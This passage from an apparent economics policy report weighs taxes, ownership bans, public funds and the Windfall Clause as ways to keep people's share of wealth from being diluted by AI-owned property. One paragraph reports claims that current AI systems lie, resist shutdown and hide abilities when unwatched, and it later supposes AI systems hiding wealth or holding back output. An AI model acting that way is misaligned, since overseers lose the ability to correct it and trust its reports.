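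Conquerors have often left people some of their property. Assadi notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and that neither the Mongols nor the conquistadors seized everything the peoples they conquered owned. This is a reason to hope that AI systems would leave people enough to live on. It is a weaker reason to expect humans to keep their share of wealth, which could fall from 50 to 5 percent through repeated partial seizures.

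### Taxing people off their land

A government could use a general land tax to take most of the income from human-owned land without seizing the land or singling out human owners. The tax would apply to AI owners too, so it would meet Hanson's condition that robots and people live under the same law. It might also avoid the economic collapse that Assadi expects a seizure to cause. Many economists think a land tax does little harm to production because owners cannot produce less land in response.

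Suppose a woman owns a small house on a plot that a data centre would rent for $200,000 a year. A tax of 50 percent of the plot's rental value would cost her $100,000 a year, even if she only lived there. She could let the plot to the data centre and keep $100,000 a year after tax, but she would then have to find another home in a market where data centres bid for land. If the tax took the full rental value, she would keep nothing from letting the plot and would have to pay $200,000 a year to stay.

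In Korinek's example of people and machines sharing land, if a government taxed away 90 percent of the rent and spent the money on machines, people would be no better off than if they owned a tenth of the land. The largest sustainable human population would fall from about 31 times the original to 6.5 times. With a 100 percent tax, people could not survive without other income, even though they still held title to all the land.

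People with other investments might be able to pay the tax, since shares would rise in value as the economy grew. Suppose the woman's investments return 10 percent a year and next year's tax is $100,000. If the tax then rises by 5 percent a year, she needs $2 million to pay it forever. If it rises by 9 percent a year, she needs $10 million, and if it rises as fast as her investments, no sum is enough. Households whose main asset is a home would be most exposed.

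AI systems would not all favour such a tax. Those that used land less productively would also lose, and they might worry about what the government would tax next. Salib and Goldstein observe that governments rarely tax foreign companies or resident non-citizens so heavily that their property rights become worthless, even though these groups have few political rights. They think this is because a country would lose the benefits of dealing with them. People with only land to offer would have less of this protection, because land cannot move to another country as skilled workers and companies can.

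The effect on people also depends on who receives the revenue. If the government divided it equally among them, people who had never owned land could gain from the tax that forced the woman out of her house.

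## Rules that could protect human claims

People still write the laws, so they can decide whether AI systems may own property, what owners must pay and who receives the money. Each rule would have drawbacks, and some would protect humanity's combined wealth without helping people who have none.

### Barring AI systems from owning property

A ban would keep legal title to all wealth in human hands, but it would not raise wages or help households without capital.

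Salib and Goldstein think a ban would also slow growth. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, they argue that AI systems that cannot refuse work or keep their earnings resemble serfs and slaves. Such workers have little reason to work hard or invent anything. Their owners may keep them from the most valuable jobs; OpenAI, for example, is unlikely to let its best model work for Anthropic. The law can also do little to control a worker that cannot sign contracts or pay damages. Owners may still grow rich from unfree labour, which helps the practice survive even though it leaves everyone else poorer.

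#### The evidence from Russian serfdom

Salib and Goldstein's main evidence is Russia's abolition of serfdom in 1861, which they say raised GDP by nearly 18 percent. The figure comes from research by the economists Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya. *This land is my land* (2018), an American Economic Association summary of that research, gives 17.7 percent for the second half of the nineteenth century, with gains of 16 percent in agriculture and 37 percent in industry.

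*The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2017) compared provinces with many serfs to provinces with few, before and after 1861, and allowed each province its own trend. An early summary, VoxEU's *Serfdom and Russian economic development*, put the gain in grain productivity at 10 percent. The 2017 draft put it at 16.5 percent and estimated that industrial output rose by 48 percent in an average province. Because the estimates changed between versions, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

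Before 1861, a Russian serf who produced more might face higher demands from his landlord the next year, so he had a reason to hide how much he could produce. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Emancipation fixed the payments, so former serfs could keep the proceeds of extra effort. Grain productivity rose only in provinces where landlords had been unable to commit to stable demands. This weakens the case for AI property rights, because a human owner who could credibly promise an AI system a fixed allowance of computing time might get much of the same benefit without letting it accumulate wealth.

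Markevich and Zhuravskaya acknowledge, however, that output per person in the American South fell sharply after abolition, partly because freed people worked fewer hours. *Catching Up and Falling Behind*, a study of Russian growth from the 1690s to the 1880s, suggests that the abolition of serfdom mattered less for later growth than many have claimed.

Even if the 18 percent gain carried over to AI, it would offset only limited dilution. People would be no worse off as long as their share of income stayed above 1/1.18, or about 85 percent. If AI systems started with 1 percent of all wealth and the growth gap were 5 percent, the human share of wealth would fall to 85 percent in about 57 years and then keep falling.

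Salib and Goldstein expect AI rights to raise the growth rate permanently. In their example, AI systems end up consuming half of all resources, but people still gain once GDP is more than double what it would have been under a ban. If rights added one percentage point to yearly growth, that would take about 70 years, assuming the AI share stopped at half. If AI wealth instead kept growing faster than human wealth, people would eventually have less than under a ban unless AI rights raised yearly growth by at least the difference between those two growth rates.

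#### Whether trained systems need a reward

The comparison between AI systems and serfs would fail if training produced systems that worked hard for their owners. A serf wanted food and rest whatever his landlord did, but an AI developer has some influence over its system's goals and can give many copies the same task to see whether one is holding back.

Salib and Goldstein reply that nobody knows how to train away every unwanted goal. They point out that current systems sometimes lie, resist being turned off, and hide their abilities until nobody is watching closely. Hiding an ability resembles what serfs did. But Salib and Goldstein cite no experiment in which an AI system worked better because it could keep the proceeds, and current systems do a lot of useful work without pay.

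They also argue that unpaid AI systems would not receive the price signals that show which work is most valuable, so an "AGI Einstein" might end up in customer service. This argument is less convincing, because the system's owner would see those prices and could earn more by selling its research. Their point about rival companies is stronger, because an owner might lose money by letting a competitor hire its best system.

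A ban on AI ownership would be hard to enforce against AI systems that control assets through humans who own them only on paper. It would also deny AI systems the stake in property law that Assadi's argument relies on. *Give AIs a stake in the future* argues that governments will be able to tax AI systems only if they have such a stake.

### Taxing AI-held wealth

A government could instead let AI systems own property and tax their wealth enough to keep the human share of total wealth from falling. Let A be AI-held wealth, H human wealth and h the human share of the total. Suppose the government taxes A at a yearly rate t and gives the revenue to people, who save all of it.

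AI-held wealth then grows at gA − t. People receive tA a year, which adds tA/H, or t(1 − h)/h, to the growth rate of their wealth. The human share stays constant if both sides grow at the same rate:

gA − t = gH + t(1 − h)/h.

The growth gap D is gA − gH, so D = t + t(1 − h)/h = t/h, and therefore

t = D × h.

The table assumes a gap of 5 percent, so with a human share of 50 percent, the tax is 2.5 percent a year. The tax can be smaller than the gap because it slows the growth of AI-held wealth and, if people save the revenue, speeds up the growth of human wealth. If they spent the revenue instead, the tax would have to equal the whole gap.

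| Human share to maintain | Tax if people save the revenue | Tax if people spend the revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 5% |

The rate in the middle column is higher when people own more, because a small amount of AI-held wealth yields little revenue compared with the human wealth that the revenue has to increase. This is not a reason to wait, because a government that acted only once the human share had fallen to 10 percent could hold it there with a low rate but would need a higher one to raise it again.

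A wealth tax would take a smaller share of income from owners who earn higher returns. A yearly tax of 2.5 percent of wealth takes half the income of an owner who earns a 5 percent return, but an eighth of the income of one who earns 20 percent.

The formula also assumes that the government knows the gap and that the tax does not change it. If officials raised the rate whenever AI systems saved more, they would recreate the ratchet effect, and AI systems would have a reason to hide their wealth or produce less. A fixed rate would avoid this but could be too low.

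A cap on AI-held wealth amounts to a 100 percent tax above some limit. A limit on each AI system would be easy to avoid, since a system could divide its wealth among copies of itself. A combined limit on all AI systems would prevent this, but once they reached it, one system could gain wealth only if another lost some. Russia's experience suggests that such a limit could reduce output. After emancipation, many peasant communes periodically redistributed land among their members. According to the American Economic Association, the land reform that strengthened these communes cancelled almost half of the productivity gain from emancipation.

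#### When AI systems own all the capital

In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider a more extreme case, in which an AI entity owns all capital and people live on what the government takes from it. Since there is no human share of wealth left to preserve, the government only has to decide how much to take now and how much to leave to grow, a choice they compare to harvesting.

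Suppose the entity has capital of 100, earns 20 percent and spends 1 percent of the resulting 120 on its own goals, leaving 118.8. A 4 percent tax on that amount gives people about 4.8 and leaves capital of about 114 for the next year. A 50 percent tax would give people about 59 in the first year, but it would also cut capital to about 59, so the same tax would raise only about 35 the next year.

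If people have logarithmic utility, the best tax rate equals the rate at which they discount the future, which Korinek and Lockwood put at about 4 percent. The AI entity's goals and productivity do not affect this tax rate. If the value of extra spending falls faster than logarithmic utility implies as people get richer, the best rate also depends on growth. In one such case, where capital earns 20 percent, the best rate is about 11 percent because people who expect to be much richer later want more of the money now.

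These rates would make people as well off as possible in the model, but they would not restore human ownership. People's income would depend permanently on a government that could still tax the owner of everything. The entity in the model also never reacts to the tax by spending more on its own goals. A real AI system might, and people would get nothing from that spending.

Korinek and Lockwood would also impose much higher taxes on rents, such as monopoly profits, because the owner would have invested without those profits. It is hard to tell a rent from the reward for a risk that happened to pay off. They suggest starting with corporate income tax, since it already applies to non-human legal entities. But companies can deduct depreciation and interest, which exempts much of the ordinary return on capital. Taxing that return would require different rules.

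### Moving out of reach

AI systems could avoid a national wealth tax by moving their wealth abroad. In about 28 years, untaxed wealth would grow to twice the size of wealth taxed at 2.5 percent a year, given equal returns and spending. If AI systems moved half their wealth abroad, the government would have to tax the rest at 5 percent to have the same overall effect, which would give them more reason to move the rest.

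Governments could tax what AI systems use instead of what they own. Software can move in minutes, but land and power lines cannot, and data centres are expensive to relocate. Growiec and colleagues point out that electricity meters already measure energy use, which would make an energy tax easier to run than a robot tax. But whoever pays the tax might pass some of the cost on to human customers, and more efficient chips would reduce the revenue.

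Growiec and colleagues also discuss a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which countries would limit the total production of robots and computing hardware. Companies would bid for tradable permits, and the state would pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. The permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax because the state would collect the money before anyone built the hardware. But the limit would slow growth, and it would work only if the main producing countries joined.

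A country that stayed out of such an agreement could attract the investment that others turned away. Argentina's government has already defended its bill on automated companies as a way to attract investors. Taxing companies on their local sales would weaken the incentive to stay out, since a company could not avoid the tax by moving its headquarters. But the tax would not cover AI systems that traded mainly with each other in a tax haven.

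### Broader human ownership

None of these measures would change how unequally people own the remaining wealth. Governments could spread ownership by investing on everyone's behalf or by giving each person a stake.

A public fund would use tax revenue to buy shares in AI companies and pay the returns to citizens. Korinek and Lockwood describe this as a form of insurance. The fund would be worth most if AI replaced most workers and revenue from taxes on wages collapsed. If AI fell short of expectations, the fund would earn little, but people would still earn wages and pay taxes on them. Unlike a tax on capital, buying shares at the market price would not discourage investment.

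A public fund could also limit dilution if it earned the same return as AI systems and reinvested as much of it. But politicians would be under pressure to pay out more, especially if many voters had no wages. If the fund paid out its entire return every year, it would stay the same size while AI-held wealth grew.

Universal basic capital would give each person a direct claim on capital. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal that would require large firms to transfer part of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. They think people should not be able to sell or accumulate these stakes, because otherwise ownership would become concentrated again. A ban on sales would also stop AI systems from buying the stakes. But someone facing a medical bill could not sell her supershares to pay it.

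#### The Windfall Clause

AI companies could promise to share exceptional profits before they earn them. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a binding commitment to donate a rising fraction of profits, measured against the output of the world economy:

| Part of the company's profits, as a fraction of world output | Fraction it donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
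| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It donates 1 percent of the $2.41 trillion in the second profit bracket and 20 percent of the $2.32 trillion in the third, for a total of $488 billion, or just under 10 percent of its profit.

A company could make this promise cheaply while such profits looked unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a 1 percent chance of a windfall and put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million. Discounting at exactly 10 percent a year gives closer to $1 billion, but either sum is small for a large technology company. The low expected cost matters legally because American courts judge a company's donations by what managers could expect when they made the commitment. If a company now put the chance of a windfall at 20 percent, the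 expected cost would be 20 times as high, and its shareholders would have more reason to object.

The brackets apply to each company separately, so the amount raised depends on how concentrated profits are. If one company's profits equalled the whole of world output, it would donate about 47 percent of them. Ten companies that each made a tenth of that profit would donate 18 percent of their combined profits, and a hundred that each made a hundredth would donate 0.9 percent. A company could therefore reduce its donations by splitting up, unless the contract prevented it.

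O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall. They prefer to start with a promise from individual companies because it requires those companies' consent rather than a political majority, and because the money could go to people in any country. But the promise would do little to limit dilution if most profits went to AI-owned companies that had never signed it.

### Korinek's three options

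Korinek proposed three policies in his 2018 talk on artificially intelligent agents. He thought the main danger to people was the scarcity of inputs such as land and energy, so the best test of the policies is whether they give people access to those inputs.

One such rule is a subsistence income, a regular payment that covers what a person needs to live. A rich machine economy could easily afford it. In the earlier example where machines own all the land and output is 215, a person would need about 0.93 on top of her wage, so supporting the original population of 1 would take less than half a percent of output. But people would share in further growth only if the payment rose with output. They would also depend entirely on whoever paid it, and a payment fixed in money could fall short if land became more expensive.

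Another rule is a "human reservation", which would give people restricted property rights, such as farmland they may sell only to each other. AI systems could then not outbid people for the land, but the economy would lose whatever else it could produce. In the earlier example of a field that an AI company wants for solar panels, reserving the field for food gives up $19,000 a year. Letting owners lease land to AI systems would avoid much of that loss, but it would not protect tenants.

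Restrictions on sale last only as long as the government maintains them. Such restrictions had protected Native American reservations, but the tribes did not control Congress, which began lifting the restrictions in 1887. The United States divided many reservations into individual plots and opened much of the remaining land to settlers. Tribal land fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934.

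Korinek's remaining option is to steer technological progress. Korinek and Lockwood explain that a tax on robots could encourage firms to develop tools that make workers more productive. The tax sacrifices some output, so it makes sense mainly where redistributing income afterwards is costly. It also stops working once human labour has lost most of its value. Governments could then steer research towards lowering the price of the things people consume. For example, growing food on less land would ease the scarcity that worries Korinek.

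### Which policies would reduce inequality among people

Growiec and colleagues compare many of these policies in a single model, published in September 2026. In the model, production requires physical capital and cognitive work, and neither can fully replace the other. People and AI systems both do the cognitive work. As long as some essential tasks need a person, human work remains scarce and keeps a share of income. Once AI can do all of them, nearly all income eventually goes to hardware, the bottleneck described earlier.

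In the long run, the policies that work best change who owns the hardware or who receives the income from it. Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital, the only policy they examine that makes ownership more equal. A basic income funded by a capital tax could equalise incomes to a similar degree, provided the payment rose with capital income. But capital ownership would stay concentrated, and the owners would have reasons to evade the tax and lobby for smaller payments.

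Growiec and colleagues rank a token tax, which charges for the use of AI models, last. It might reduce inequality at first, because ownership of AI software is even more concentrated than ownership of capital. But once hardware became the bottleneck, software would earn a shrinking share of income and the tax would raise little revenue.

The middle column below gives their results for an economy that AI has fully automated. The results cover inequality among people, on the assumption that people avoid an AI takeover. The last column gives this report's inference about how each policy would affect wealth that AI systems own.

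| Policy | Income inequality among people | AI-held wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Unaffected, unless AI-owned firms must contribute shares |
| Capital tax with basic income | Lower | Grows more slowly, if the tax applies to it |
| Computing and robot permits with basic income | Lower | Grows more slowly, because new hardware costs more |
| Land or energy tax with basic income | Somewhat lower | Grows more slowly, unless AI systems can use less of either |
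| Consumption tax with basic income | Somewhat lower | Largely unaffected, if AI spending escapes the tax |
| Token tax with basic income | Unchanged | Little affected |

The policy that best reduces inequality among people may not be the one that best protects human claims from dilution. Universal basic capital, for example, could divide human wealth equally while AI systems came to own most of the economy. A capital tax that also applied to assets owned by AI systems would address both problems.

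The model includes income that autonomous AI systems take for their own purposes. Growiec and colleagues note that this income affects people in a given country in the same way as income that goes to foreign owners. It can reduce inequality among the country's people while also reducing their total income.

Suppose two people each earn 20 from work and one also receives 60 from capital, so their incomes are 80 and 20. If AI systems take half of the capital income, the two are left with 50 and 20. The richer person's income falls from 4 times the poorer person's to 2.5 times, but their combined income falls from 100 to 70 and the poorer person gains nothing.

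The improvement in equality depends on people having other income that is more evenly spread, such as wages. If two people lived entirely on capital and received 80 and 20, losing half would leave them with 40 and 10, and the richer one would still have four times as much as the other.
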